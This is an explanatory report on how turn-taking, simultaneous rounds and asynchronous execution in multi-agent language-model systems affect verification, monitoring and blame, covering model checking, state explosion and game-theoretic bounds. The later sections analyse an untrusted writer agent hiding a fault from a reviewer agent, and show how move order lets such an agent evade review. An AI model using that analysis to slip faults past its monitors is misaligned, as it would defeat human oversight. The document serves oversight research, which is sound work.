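# Turn-taking and concurrent action in multi-agent AI systems: effects on verification, monitoring and blame

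## What it means for AI agents to take turns or act at once

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work on a shared task or in shared surroundings. Each program, called an agent, takes in information, decides what to do and acts. Most agents today consist of a large language model, which makes the decisions, and tools for carrying them out, such as a file editor or a command line. Companies use teams of these agents to write software, run computer clusters and draft documents. A single agent produces text piece by piece and can process only a limited amount at once, so a team that divides the work may finish sooner and take on larger jobs.

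*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as having private contexts and a shared state. Each agent's context is a growing record of its instructions, its output and the results of its tool calls. The shared state, which includes files, database tables and server settings, is outside every context. An agent can learn about or change the shared state only through tool calls that read or write it. The result of a read stays in the agent's context as a premise, unaltered even if another agent later changes the original. Agents may also exchange messages, which the system delivers by copying text from one context into another.

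A multi-agent system needs an interaction protocol, the set of rules that determines which agent may act when and what each has seen by the time it acts. The overseer is the person, program or model that checks the agents' work and can intervene. Overseeing agents may seem easier when they take turns than when they all act at once, and some agent software companies give similar advice.

### How current systems schedule their agents

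Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software kit for building agent teams, includes five ready-made patterns. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), all five have been stable since July 2026. The simplest is the sequential pipeline, in which agents run one after another in an order the builder defines. Microsoft suggests it for work like drafting, reviewing and polishing a text, where each stage needs the result of the one before.

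In a managed group chat, an orchestrator chooses the next speaker by rotation, by code or by asking a language model. In Microsoft's example, a copywriter agent proposes a slogan for an electric car, a reviewer agent finds half of it too abstract, the copywriter revises it, and the reviewer approves. The exchange is capped at five turns. Each agent keeps its own record of the conversation. After each turn, the orchestrator copies the new reply into every other agent's record before choosing the next speaker, so whoever speaks next has the whole conversation.

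Handoff, another of the five patterns, lets an agent pass control to another agent. In the pattern that Microsoft calls magentic, a manager agent writes a plan, assigns the work, checks progress after each round and replans if progress stalls. The builder sets only outer limits, such as ten rounds and two restarts. The concurrent pattern runs the agents in parallel and gathers their results. AG2, a competing toolkit, offers similar options for its group chats. A language model or a human can pick the next speaker, or the choice can follow a rotation, a random draw or a function that the builder writes.

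Teams of parallel sub-agents are common in coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code runs them, and Lyu and colleagues report that Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Running agents in parallel is hard because they share state. Claude Code's agent teams are told to work on separate sets of files, while other systems give each agent its own copy of the project and merge the copies at the end. Many systems run one agent at a time, which is safe, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, but loses the speed that parallel teams are meant to provide.

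Microsoft recommends the sequential or the concurrent pattern when a workflow should stay deterministic. "Deterministic" can only refer to the schedule here, since a language model's text may differ from run to run. The advice groups fully serial and fully parallel work, which are usually contrasted, because the builder fixes both schedules in advance. In the other patterns, somebody, often a model, decides the order as the work goes along.

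### Four protocols on one task

Suppose three agents are building a small program that removes duplicate records from a customer list. The planner decides what counts as a duplicate, the writer writes the code and the reviewer tests it.

Under a *fixed turn order*, the builder sets the sequence of agents before the run, such as a planner, then a writer, then a reviewer. Suppose they are building a program to merge duplicate records. The planner decides that two records with the same email address are duplicates, and the writer codes that rule. The reviewer reads the rule and the code, runs the program, and notices that it has merged the records of a married couple who share an email address. The reviewer can report the fault, but no agent can fix it unless the sequence includes another round.

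A *turn order chosen during the run* makes the repair possible. A manager reads the reviewer's report and calls on the planner, because the rule is wrong and the code follows it faithfully. A worse manager would call on the writer, who would patch the code for that one couple. Only one agent acts at a time, and it sees everything that came before, but nobody can know the sequence beforehand. This kind of order can be hard to distinguish from a fixed one. In one of Microsoft's code samples, a researcher agent continues until its message contains the words "I have finished", and then the writer takes over. Anyone can read that rule in advance, but the sequence still depends on what the researcher writes, so this too is an order chosen during the run.

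Both protocols are forms of turn-taking, in which exactly one agent acts at each step and sees all earlier actions.

In a *simultaneous round*, all three agents work from the customer's request alone. The planner drafts a rule, the writer drafts code, and the reviewer drafts tests. The system reveals all three drafts at once, after the last is submitted. Together, the agents' choices form a joint action. The code can't influence the tests, which may be an advantage. But the rule, the code and the tests may each use a different definition of a duplicate, in which case the agents need a second round to reconcile them.

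*Asynchronous execution* has no rounds and no common clock; each agent acts when it is ready. For example, suppose the writer reads the plan and starts coding. The planner then tightens the rule to "same email address and same name", to allow for married couples who share an email address. The reviewer reads the new plan and rejects code that was correct under the old rule. This would not have happened if the writer had started a minute later. Three agents taking one action each can act in six orders, or interleavings, and the number grows steeply with the number of agents and actions.

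### When an agent acts and what it has seen

In turn-taking, unlike in a simultaneous round, agents act at separate times, and the later ones know what the earlier ones did. Either feature can change without the other.

Sealed bids are the textbook case of simultaneous moves in game theory. Suppose three contractors submit sealed bids on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the client opens them all on Thursday. Their moves count as simultaneous because Wednesday's bidder knew no more about the other bids than Monday's did. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a concurrent game. The police question two accomplices in separate rooms, and neither learns what the other has chosen. The analysis is the same whether or not the two interviews take place in the same hour.

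Anyone who builds a group chat can make the same separation. In Microsoft's design, one step copies a reply to the other agents and another picks the next speaker. If an orchestrator held back every reply until each agent had spoken once, the rotation and the pauses between turns would remain, but the round would be strategically simultaneous because no agent would see another's reply before giving its own.

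Arguments for taking turns should therefore be separated by whether they depend on later agents seeing earlier actions. Hiding those actions from later agents still lets an overseer step in between turns, but it prevents each agent from checking the work of the one before. If seeing an earlier answer makes an agent more likely to copy it, hiding that answer would be an improvement.

### The concurrent game structure

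The standard mathematical model of these arrangements comes from Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, who call it a concurrent game structure. Its parts are:

- a number *k* of agents, or players;
- a finite set *Q* of states, each a possible situation of the whole system, with labels for the facts that hold in it, such as "tests passed";
- for every agent *a* and state *q*, a number d_a(q) of available actions, which is at least 1;
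- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one action from every agent and returns the next state.

So δ(*q*, j₁, …, j_k) is the state that follows *q* when agent 1 takes action j₁, agent 2 takes action j₂, and so on. An agent with nothing to decide has a single action, in effect "wait". Mogavero and colleagues illustrate the definition with rock-paper-scissors, which has three states: undecided, won by Alice, and won by Bob. In the undecided state, the next state depends on both players' choices. Of the nine joint actions, three lead to Alice's victory, three lead to Bob's, and three are ties, which leave the game undecided.

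A structure is turn-based when, in every state, only one agent has a real choice of actions and the others can only wait. *ATLsc with partial observation* (Laroussinie, Markey and Sangnier, 2015) defines the condition by giving each state an owner, whose action alone determines the next state.

"Turn-based" in this literature covers more than a fixed turn order, in which the number of steps taken is enough to determine who moves. Alur and colleagues give the example of a railway crossing with four states. A train outside the gate may stay there or ask to enter. Once it has asked, the controller may grant the request, refuse it or delay. A train with permission may enter or give up the permission. When the train is in the gate, the controller may keep the gate closed to others or reopen it. The train chooses the move in two of the states and the controller in the other two, but who moves next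 can depend on what the controller chooses. After a refusal the train moves next, and after a delay the controller moves again.

When a manager chooses which agent speaks next, a formal model of the system has to include the manager as an additional player. In what Alur and colleagues call a turn-based asynchronous structure, a scheduler selects one of the other players at each state, and that player's action determines the next state. They add a fairness constraint that rules out runs in which the scheduler neglects some player forever. Microsoft's sample instructions for an orchestrator that is itself a language model include a similar requirement: "Only finish after both have contributed meaningfully". The formal constraint excludes unfair runs by assumption, but a language model may not follow its instructions, so an overseer also has to consider the orchestrator's behaviour.

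The same structure can also model asynchronous execution. The scheduler then represents network delays and differences in how fast the agents generate text, and nobody controls it. But a player in the basic model sees the full history of states when it chooses, whereas a language-model agent may write based on something it read ten minutes ago. To represent this, a modeller has to treat the read and the write as separate steps and include the remembered value in the state.

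Turn-taking is also one end of a scale that measures how many agents can act at once. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) define games in which at most *b* agents choose an action in each state. Turn-based games are the case *b* = 1. They set this limit to reduce the size of the transition table. Because their games include chance, the table needs an entry for every pair of states and every joint action. With *k* agents and two actions each, that can mean |V|² × 2^k entries, where |V| is the number of states. Limiting each state to *b* active agents reduces this to |V|² × 2^b. For ten agents, taking turns cuts the second factor from 1,024 to 2.

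A drawback of taking turns is that the model needs more states, because each state must record whose turn it is. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) builds simultaneous and turn-based versions of a game played on a graph between a runner and a demon. The turn-based version needs two copies of each state in the simultaneous version, one for the runner's turn and one for the demon's.

Laroussinie and colleagues model what agents can see separately, by listing which states look alike to each agent. They require an agent to choose the same action after any two histories that it cannot tell apart. With this addition, they can convert any simultaneous game into a turn-based one. The agents move one after another in an arbitrary order, through intermediate states that are indistinguishable to all of them, so nobody gains information by moving late, as with sealed bids. With three agents that have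 two actions each, the simultaneous game has one decision state with eight joint actions. In the converted game, the first agent decides in one state, the second in either of two that look the same to it, and the third in any of four, which makes seven decision states and the same eight results. They also translate each property to be checked so that it skips the intermediate states, and they prove that a property holds in the original game exactly when its translation holds in the converted one.

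Alur and colleagues give two versions of an example in which a process can switch a variable *x* from false to true, while its environment sets a second variable *y* at every step. In the first version, the environment chooses *y* without knowing what the process is doing to *x* in the same step. In the second, it can also set *y* to the new value of *x* or to the opposite, which amounts to seeing the process's move first. Both versions allow exactly the same sequences of values, but only the environment that sees the move can guarantee that *x* and *y* stay equal at all times. An overseer who has only the sequence of values cannot tell which version produced it. If that matters for the overseer's purpose, the log of a run has to record what each agent had seen when it acted, as well as what it did.

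### Verifying, monitoring and attributing blame

"Easier to oversee" can mean at least three things, which fall at different times.

Verification happens before the run. The main technique is model checking, which *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) describes as testing a mathematical model of a system against a requirement written in a formal logic of time. One requirement might be that no code reaches customers before the reviewer has approved it. The check is automatic and covers every behaviour the model allows, including any that test runs miss.

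In monitoring, an overseer watches the agents during the run and may stop or correct them. Agent kits provide points where the overseer can step in. In Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration*, the chat manager checks every round whether to consult a human, then whether to end the conversation, and then selects the next agent. Microsoft also lets builders mark certain tools as needing approval, so that the workflow pauses for a human before the tool runs.

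After a failure, the overseer attributes blame to learn which agent to repair, retrain or remove. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, asks for tools that trace failures to specific agents, interactions or chains of delegation. It lists these alongside tools for inspecting groups of agents while they run.

Success at verification, monitoring or assigning blame does not ensure success at the other two. A proof that every release needs the reviewer's approval does not help detect a reviewer who approves everything. A full record of events may still leave nobody to blame, as in a run that Lyu and colleagues measured on a live computer cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version, and a second agent copied one of those services just before the repair reached it. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy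 remained. The record gives the time of each step to the second, and neither agent had reasoned badly given what it knew.

Suppliers of agent software already recommend turns, or a set order, on several of these grounds. Microsoft (2026) credits the group chat with transparency, while warning that it becomes complex and slow as agents join. AG2 recommends predetermined paths for compliance work with required approval chains, and for debugging. These are recommendations to builders, and they mix the schedule, the visibility of earlier moves and the fixing of the order in advance. Taken apart by task, the idea that turn-taking helps oversight becomes three claims, each of which can be true or false on its own:

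1. Before a run, it is easier to prove that a system has some required property if its agents take turns than if the same agents act in simultaneous rounds or asynchronously.
2. During a run, an overseer is more likely to notice a harmful action, and to stop it in time, if the agents take turns.
3. After a failure, an overseer can more reliably identify the agent and the step responsible if the agents took turns.

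## How many orderings a verifier must check

For verification before a run, the main argument for turn-taking is that it leaves fewer orderings to check. A model checker has to cover every course a run could take, and agents that act whenever they are ready can carry out the same actions in a great many orders.

Model checking tests a model of the system against a requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes the usual model, a Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states, the possible steps between them, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. For language-model agents, a state records the progress of the task, the agents' memory and their tool calls so far. The steps are the agents' actions, and the labels mark facts that matter for safety, such as whether private data has leaked. The language model can be modelled as a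 "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may return any of its possible answers, so the checker has to allow for all of them.

The simplest checkers search the model exhaustively. *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (Misra and Roy, 2018) describes the basic procedure. Starting from the initial state, the checker works out every step that any agent could take next, moves to each resulting state and repeats. It keeps a table of visited states so that it doesn't explore any of them twice. If it reaches a state that breaks the requirement, it reports the path to that state as a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, no run of the model breaks the requirement.

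The table of visited states usually takes the most memory, and it can grow exponentially as agents are added. This growth is called state explosion. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) models a ring of learning agents that share what they know, with an attacker among them. The model had 165 states with two agents, 8,917 with three, about 460,000 with four and 21 million with five. With six, the checker ran out of memory. Part of the growth comes from the variables inside each agent, and part from the orders in which the agents can act.

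### Counting the orderings

Suppose *n* agents each have *k* actions to carry out, and each agent's own actions come in a set sequence. A run is then a sequence of *nk* actions. There would be (*nk*)! such sequences if every action could go anywhere. But only one of the *k*! arrangements of an agent's own actions is allowed, so the total shrinks by a factor of *k*! for each agent:

(*nk*)! / (*k*!)^*n*

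A position is the number of actions each agent has completed, and there are fewer positions than orderings. Each agent can have completed between 0 and *k* actions, so *n* agents have (*k* + 1)^*n* possible positions. A fixed turn order allows only one sequence, with *nk* + 1 positions including the start.

For the planner, writer and reviewer of the earlier example, with four actions each, the first formula gives 12! / (4!)³ = 479,001,600 / 13,824 = 34,650 orderings. Adding a fourth agent, also with four actions, multiplies that number by 1,820.

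| Team | Orderings, any order | Positions, any order | Positions, fixed turn order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 4 actions each | 34,650 | 125 | 13 |
| 4 agents, 4 actions each | 63,063,000 | 625 | 17 |

Misra and Roy give the special case in which each of *n* agents has a single action. There are then *n*! possible orderings and 2^*n* states, while any one ordering passes through only *n* + 1 states.

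What the agents remember determines whether the checker's workload depends on the number of orderings or the number of positions. If orderings that reach the same position also leave everything else the same, the checker only has to explore each position once, and 125 is the relevant number. Language-model agents often don't meet this condition. A writer that read the plan before the planner changed it has a different context from one that read it afterwards, even if both have completed two actions, so one position can correspond to several states. If every agent's context lists all actions in the order they happened, each of the 34,650 orderings ends in a different state.

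### Concurrency as free turn-taking

The standard way to model asynchronous agents is interleaving semantics, which *Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues, 2020) applies to multi-agent systems. Each agent is an automaton with its own local states. In the combined model, agents take steps one at a time, in any order, and move together only for a shared event such as a handover. If agents A and B work at the same moment, the model contains both orders, A before B and B before A.

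So asynchronous agents already act one at a time in the verifier's model, except at shared events, but the model has no rule for which agent acts next. The drop from 34,650 orderings to one comes entirely from fixing the order, not from having the agents act one at a time.

A verifier must therefore check many orderings again when a manager picks the next speaker during the run. In *ProgRouter* (2026), for example, a coordinator model dispatches one worker agent at each step, and the verifier has to allow for any choice it might make. With three workers and twelve dispatches, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences. This is about fifteen times the asynchronous count, because the coordinator need not call each worker exactly four times. Forbidding it from calling the same worker twice in a row reduces the number to 6,144.

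Simultaneous rounds have no interleavings. Three agents that act together in four rounds pass through five positions, compared with 13 in a fixed turn order, so turn-taking has no advantage by this measure. With simultaneous rounds, the complexity is in the joint actions instead.

Some requirements can be checked without going through every ordering. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that converts a workflow from any of four agent toolkits into a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each permitted transition. To check that no run reaches a sensitive tool without human approval, the checker removes the human-approval nodes and searches for a remaining path to that tool. The work grows with the size of the graph, not with the number of sequences a manager could produce from it. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes took about 105 milliseconds.

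Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included. Five had structural faults and ten had no human-approval step, though some of those ten involved such low-risk work that they arguably didn't need one. One of the faulty workflows was a brainstorming group with a fixed rotation, whose agents would have taken turns forever because no path led to the exit.

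The method is fast partly because the graph leaves out so much, including what the agents write. The tool defines a run as a single path through the graph, so when a workflow splits into parallel branches, each path follows only one branch and the check does not cover how the branches interleave. If a manager adds agents or changes the permitted transitions during a run, the earlier result no longer applies and the check must be repeated.

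### The branching that a fixed order leaves

Fixing the order of actions does not limit the choices each agent can make. If each of the twelve actions has two possible results, such as "approve" and "reject", a single fixed order still allows 2¹² = 4,096 histories. That is far fewer than the roughly 142 million possible with free ordering, but the number still doubles with every further action. A language model also has far more than two possible replies. With a thousand per turn, twelve turns give 10³⁶ histories.

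Verifiers reduce the number of cases to check by leaving out history that doesn't affect the requirement. Suppose the requirement depends only on the latest verdict. Each state then needs to record only the step number and that verdict, so the 4,096 histories reduce to 25 states (the start, plus two after each action). A modeller can simplify a language model in the same way by sorting all its replies into a few classes. The result holds whatever the model writes, provided that the surrounding program sorts every reply into one of those classes, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer approves only good code.

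Another way to avoid the branching is to assume that calls to a language model are deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same output. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) makes this assumption. Some production systems enforce it by recording outputs and replaying them. Otherwise, deployed models vary from call to call, and Khan acknowledges that even choosing the most likely word every time doesn't make them fully deterministic. The paper's searches for counterexamples were also small, with two agents and at most four operations.

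A verifier has less to check when fewer branches leave each state. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) reduces the branching for agents that learned to play turn-based games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. At each state the search reaches, the checker runs the neural network of the agent whose turn it is and follows only the action the network outputs. Chance events in the game still branch, but the agents' decisions don't. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities and no choices, so a standard tool can compute how likely any given event is.

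Gross compared following the trained agents' choices with checking the whole game, in which any agent may take any available action. In a simple gambling game, the whole-game method could handle at most 23 agents, with 100,663,296 states. The method that followed the trained agents could handle more than 100, and its model for 100 agents had just 100 states. Both methods used the same turn-based game, so the difference comes from knowing what each agent will do, not from turn-taking.

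The result covers only these particular networks, so retraining any of them means repeating the verification. If a network's policy is probabilistic, the method assumes the agent always takes its most probable action, so it checks a simplified version of the agent. The method also requires agents to see the full current state and choose their actions based on it. Querying the networks takes 5 seconds in total for 25 agents and 296 seconds for 100.

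For a full battle in a simplified Pokémon game, the whole-game method ran out of memory and Gross's method failed to finish in 24 hours. Gross's method could analyze the end of a battle, with 20 hit points and one healing item left, and calculated a 0.65 probability that the first agent would use the item. It needed 6,720 states, whereas the whole-game model ran out of memory at more than 31 million. A team of language models has far more possible states than a Pokémon battle, and its agents act on long transcripts, so a verifier would probably have to simplify their contexts drastically before using this approach.

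### Letting one ordering stand for many

Most of the possible orderings in an asynchronous system differ in ways that don't matter, which is a good reason to doubt that such systems are too large to check. If the planner tidies its private notes while the writer reformats its own code, the notes and code end up the same in either order. The two actions are independent, so the checker needs to try only one order.

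Partial-order reduction builds this observation into the search. In Misra and Roy's account, it works as follows:

1. At each state, the checker lists every action that some agent could take next.
2. It picks a subset to explore, called the ample set. The usual candidate is everything that one particular agent could do next.
3. It tests whether it can safely leave the other actions for later. The subset must contain an action whenever any action is possible. No action that depends on a member of the subset may be able to happen before some member does. And the search must not put off an action forever by going round a loop.
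4. If the subset passes, the checker explores only that subset. If no agent's actions pass, it explores them all.

The dependence test in the third step must consider what can happen later, and running it exactly can be as hard as the original problem. Checkers instead use tests that need less computation but sometimes lead them to explore more orderings than necessary.

The requirement also affects which actions count as independent. Jamroga and colleagues treat two events as independent if they belong to different agents and at least one of them changes no fact that appears in the requirement. In their example, two trains share a tunnel controlled by a signal, and the requirement concerns which train is in the tunnel. A train that has left the tunnel eventually returns to the waiting point. That return affects neither the other train nor the requirement, so the checker can always process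 the return first and skip the runs in which the other train enters the tunnel before the return. This reduces the model from eight states to five.

For the team with twelve actions, the gain depends on what the agents share. If they all work on separate files, one ordering is enough, and the checker visits 13 positions, as it would under a fixed turn order. The builder could let such agents run freely without adding to the checker's work. If only each agent's last action writes to a common file, only the order of those three writes matters, which leaves six cases. If all twelve actions change the same file and their order affects the result, the checker must cover all 34,650 orderings.

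A group chat that copies every reply to every agent is an example of the last case. Each reply changes what all the other agents read next, so no two turns are independent. Letting agents see each other's work may help them catch mistakes, but it also removes the independence this reduction relies on. For a team like that, only a fixed turn order removes the need to check multiple orderings.

Jamroga and colleagues extended the method from questions about what will happen to questions about what agents can bring about, such as whether the controller can keep a train out of the tunnel whatever the trains do. They proved that the reduction preserves the answers to a large class of these questions when each agent sees only its own local state. The reduction fails for agents with perfect information, which always know the state of the whole system. Such an agent could notice which of two independent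 events came first and act on it, so the verifier can't treat the two orderings as interchangeable.

Their proof covered agents without memory, which choose only from their current local state. *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to language-model agents, which carry long transcripts. It shows that the reduction also works for agents that remember everything they have observed. Even on the smaller model, checking what agents with memory and a partial view can bring about is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Gurov and colleagues offer a method whose positive answers are reliable but which sometimes reaches no answer.

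### Smaller models and separate checks

These reductions have had mixed results in practice. In *STV+Reductions*, Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues (2021) automated partial-order reduction in a tool for checking strategic abilities. Drawing on case studies of voting systems, they wrote that state explosion still "prevents verification of anything but toy models". Jamroga and Kim concluded that reductions that lose no information are usually too weak.

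They deleted variables from the model instead. The reduced model can do everything the original could, and possibly some things it couldn't, so a requirement that holds in every run of the reduced model also holds in the original, but a violation may be a false alarm. For the ring of five learning agents, the reduction cut the number of states from 21 million to about 150,000 and the running time from 123 seconds to 1.2. But the largest ring they could check grew only from five agents to seven, because each extra agent still multiplied the number of states by roughly fifteen.

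Symmetry also reduces the number of positions to check when several agents are identical. If the planner, writer and reviewer were three copies of one program with the same instructions, a verifier would need to track only how many had reached each stage, and the 125 positions would shrink to 35. This reduction doesn't apply to teams with specialised roles. State counts can also overstate the difficulty, since some checkers don't list states one by one. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, found that symbolic algorithms, which handle whole sets of states at once, significantly outperformed algorithms that list states explicitly.

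Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined model. The verifier writes down an assumption about how an agent's neighbours behave, usually a much smaller model than the neighbours themselves. The verifier then checks that the agent meets its own goal whenever the assumption holds, and that the neighbours satisfy the assumption. If both checks succeed for every agent concerned, the goals hold for the whole team, even if the agents act asynchronously.

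Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, tried this on robots that carry packages through a factory. The robots had to deliver at least one package before any of them ran out of energy. For three robots in the smallest factory, the full model had about 550,000 states, and the search for a strategy timed out. Separate checks used 27,000 states and took less than a hundredth of a second. In a larger factory, the full model for three robots didn't fit in memory, while the separate checks succeeded with 440,000 states. With four robots, even the separate checks timed out.

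The robots' success depended on a person guessing that the first robot had enough energy to deliver a package alone. That guess let the researchers split the team's goal into one goal per robot. Other goals can't be split this way. Mikulski and colleagues give the example of two trains that can cooperate so that both keep using the tunnel forever. Checking each train separately cannot prove this, because each needs the other's cooperation. Their second rule checks groups of agents together and can in principle prove every true statement of this kind, but in the worst case the group is the whole team.

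The second check is the weak point for language-model agents, because nobody can prove that a model's replies will always satisfy an assumption. A builder would have to enforce the assumption from outside the model, for instance with a program that rejects any message in the wrong form.

### A model-checking run for language-model agents

One of the larger published runs for language-model agents concerns a server that sits between the agents and their shared data. The server, described in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), logs which version of each item an agent has read. When the agent tries to save its work, the server rejects the save if another item the agent has read has changed in the meantime. The agents don't have to take turns, and they can save to different items in parallel.

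Khan checked an abstract model of this procedure exhaustively for three agents. The search covered 20,763,484 distinct states, along paths of up to 28 steps, and found no violations. It checked, among other properties, that no agent's log is ever ahead of the saved versions, and that no agent saves work after a logged read of another item has gone out of date. The four-agent model has not yet been checked in full. Khan ran only a reduced version, with tighter limits on version numbers and retries, which had 2,811,301 states and also no violations.

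Three agents with four actions each have only 125 positions, so nearly all of the 20 million states come from details of the procedure, such as version numbers and logs. None come from what the agents write, which the procedure treats as opaque text.

The run therefore doesn't check whether the agents' work fits together, so two agents can save contradictory designs without breaking any of the checked properties. It also covers only reads that pass through the server. An agent may instead rely on something it remembers from earlier in its conversation, and on Khan's main test workload this hid 73.9% of the references within a single step from the server. According to the agents' own reports of what they used, keeping the log for a whole session makes most of these references visible, but Khan found those reports overstated. The model also assumes that agents don't forge their requests. The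 check applies only to the abstract procedure, and although Khan tested the actual server code, he did not prove that it follows the model.

The limit of three or four agents matters less because Khan also proved the two main properties for any number of agents. The proof uses the rules of the procedure to show that if the property holds before a step, it holds after it, whichever agent takes the step. A computer checked the proof, which relies on one basic assumption about functions that Khan left unproved. The proof doesn't list the states, so it avoids both state explosion and the need to check each ordering.

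Builders can also avoid the search by generating the agents' programs from a common plan. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) introduces a language for describing all the messages in a workflow and a method for deriving each agent's program from that description. The derived programs can never deadlock, which would mean all of them waiting for one another. This holds even when a planning model writes the workflow during the run, as long as the workflow passes an automatic check before the agents start. The guarantee doesn't yet cover a language model that fails to answer.

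## What agents can guarantee against each other

A search for reachable bad states treats all agents alike. The checker reports any combination of their choices that leads to a bad release, even if it includes a reviewer approving code that failed its tests. An overseer usually trusts some agents more than others, and so needs to answer narrower questions, such as whether the reviewer can keep bad code from reaching customers whatever the writer does, or whether the planner and the writer together could get bad code past the reviewer.

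Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a formal language for asking such questions about a concurrent game structure. Mogavero and colleagues give this formula as an example:

⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩ G ¬fail

The formula means "α and β have strategies that keep the system out of failure forever, whatever the other agents do". The double brackets enclose the coalition, G means "at every point from now on", and ¬ means "not". A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from the history so far. If α is the planner and β the reviewer, the formula is true when the two can together prevent failure whatever the writer does.

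Searching for reachable bad states is a special case of checking an ATL formula, under the definitions in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023). The formula is true only if every run avoids failure when its brackets contain no agents, and true if at least one run does when they contain all the agents. ATL can also express what any coalition in between can guarantee.

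For a requirement like this one, a verifier can work backwards:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not failures.
2. Remove a state if, whichever actions the coalition takes there, the other agents have actions that lead out of the set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out. The coalition can avoid failure forever from exactly the states that remain.

Alur and colleagues, who introduced ATL, proved that a verifier can do this in time proportional to the size of the transition table, whether the agents act in turn or simultaneously. Checking can take longer in ATL\*, an extension that expresses more elaborate requirements by allowing any pattern of events over time inside the formula. Mogavero and colleagues report that the time can be doubly exponential in the size of the input.

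In step 2, the coalition's actions must work against everything the others might do, so the result is the same as if the coalition had moved first and the others had seen its choice. In a simultaneous round the others can't see that choice, so the coalition may do better than the formula suggests. A game with two coins shows the size of the difference.

### Matching pennies

Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. One player, the matcher, gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. The value of the game to a player is the highest average payoff that the player can guarantee, whatever the other player does.

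If the matcher moves first and the opponent sees the coin, the opponent always plays the opposite side, and the value to the matcher is 0. If the matcher moves second, it sees the opponent's coin and copies it, and the value is 1.

If they move simultaneously, the value is 1/2. If the matcher plays heads with probability *p*, its average payoff is *p* against heads and 1 − *p* against tails. It can guarantee only the smaller of the two, which is largest when *p* = 1/2. The opponent can hold the matcher to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so no strategy can guarantee the matcher more. The same three values apply to the opponent.

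A software team can play this game too. Suppose the writer hides a fault in one of two files and the reviewer has time to test only one. If the reviewer can see which file the writer changed, it always catches the fault. If neither sees the other's choice, the reviewer catches it half the time. If the writer can see which file the reviewer is testing, the reviewer never catches it. With *n* files, the reviewer's chance when neither sees the other's choice falls to 1/*n*, and the other two results don't change.

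Turn-taking can therefore help or hurt the reviewer, depending on who goes last. A builder who fixes the order can put the trusted agent after the untrusted one. If a manager picks the next speaker during the run, and the verifier can't rule out that the writer influences the manager, it is safer to assume that the writer gets the last move.

### Bounds from the order of moves

The three values always come in this order. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the reviewer's payoff when the reviewer takes action *a* and the adversary takes action *b*, and let *v* be the value of the simultaneous round to the reviewer. Then

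max_a min_b *u*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *v* ≤ min_b max_a *u*(*a*, *b*)

The left side is the value when the reviewer moves first and the adversary sees the move. The reviewer can take the same action in the simultaneous round. The adversary can't see that action before choosing, so it can't hurt the reviewer more than its best reply would, and the reviewer gets at least as much as when it moves first.

The right side is the value when the adversary moves first. Let *b*\* be the action the adversary would choose then. If the adversary plays *b*\* in the simultaneous round, the reviewer's payoff is an average of the numbers *u*(*a*, *b*\*), so it can't exceed the largest of them. That largest number equals the right side, so the reviewer can't guarantee more than the right side.

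In a game of several rounds, the verifier works backward from the last round, treating each state's value as the payoff for reaching it. Lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of an earlier one, so the inequality holds in every round back to the first.

This matters when someone models a simultaneous system as a turn-based one, perhaps because the turn-based tools are faster. If the adversary moves last in the model, the real system does at least as well as any guarantee the verifier proves, but if the adversary moves first, the verifier can certify a guarantee that the real system doesn't have. Suppose the writer and the reviewer play the two-file game simultaneously ten times. Using a model in which the writer always goes first, the verifier would certify that the reviewer catches every fault. In the real system, a writer that picks files at random gets at least one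 fault through with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The mistake is easy to make because it's natural to draw the workflow with writing before reviewing.

The safe order also has a drawback, because it gives 0 for a reviewer that would catch half the faults. A verifier can learn more from the inequality by solving the game in both orders. If the two answers agree, they equal the value of the simultaneous game. That would happen here if the reviewer had time to test both files, since it would catch the fault in either order. If the answers differ, the difference is the most an agent could gain by hiding its move.

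Asynchronous agents have no fixed turn order to reverse. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) discuss timed games, in which each player picks an action and a delay, and the player with the shortest delay goes next. They point out that such a game can't be rewritten as a turn-based one, because nobody knows in advance who will choose the shortest delay. The verifier can still get the lower bound by assuming the adversary sees everyone else's choice at each step, which can only make the adversary stronger than it really is.

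### Randomised strategies

In a two-player turn-based game where both players see the current state, the best strategy can be to choose one fixed action for each state. Choosing at random gives no advantage, because the opponent sees the result before replying. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, call this fact classical for games where the payoff is the long-run average reward.

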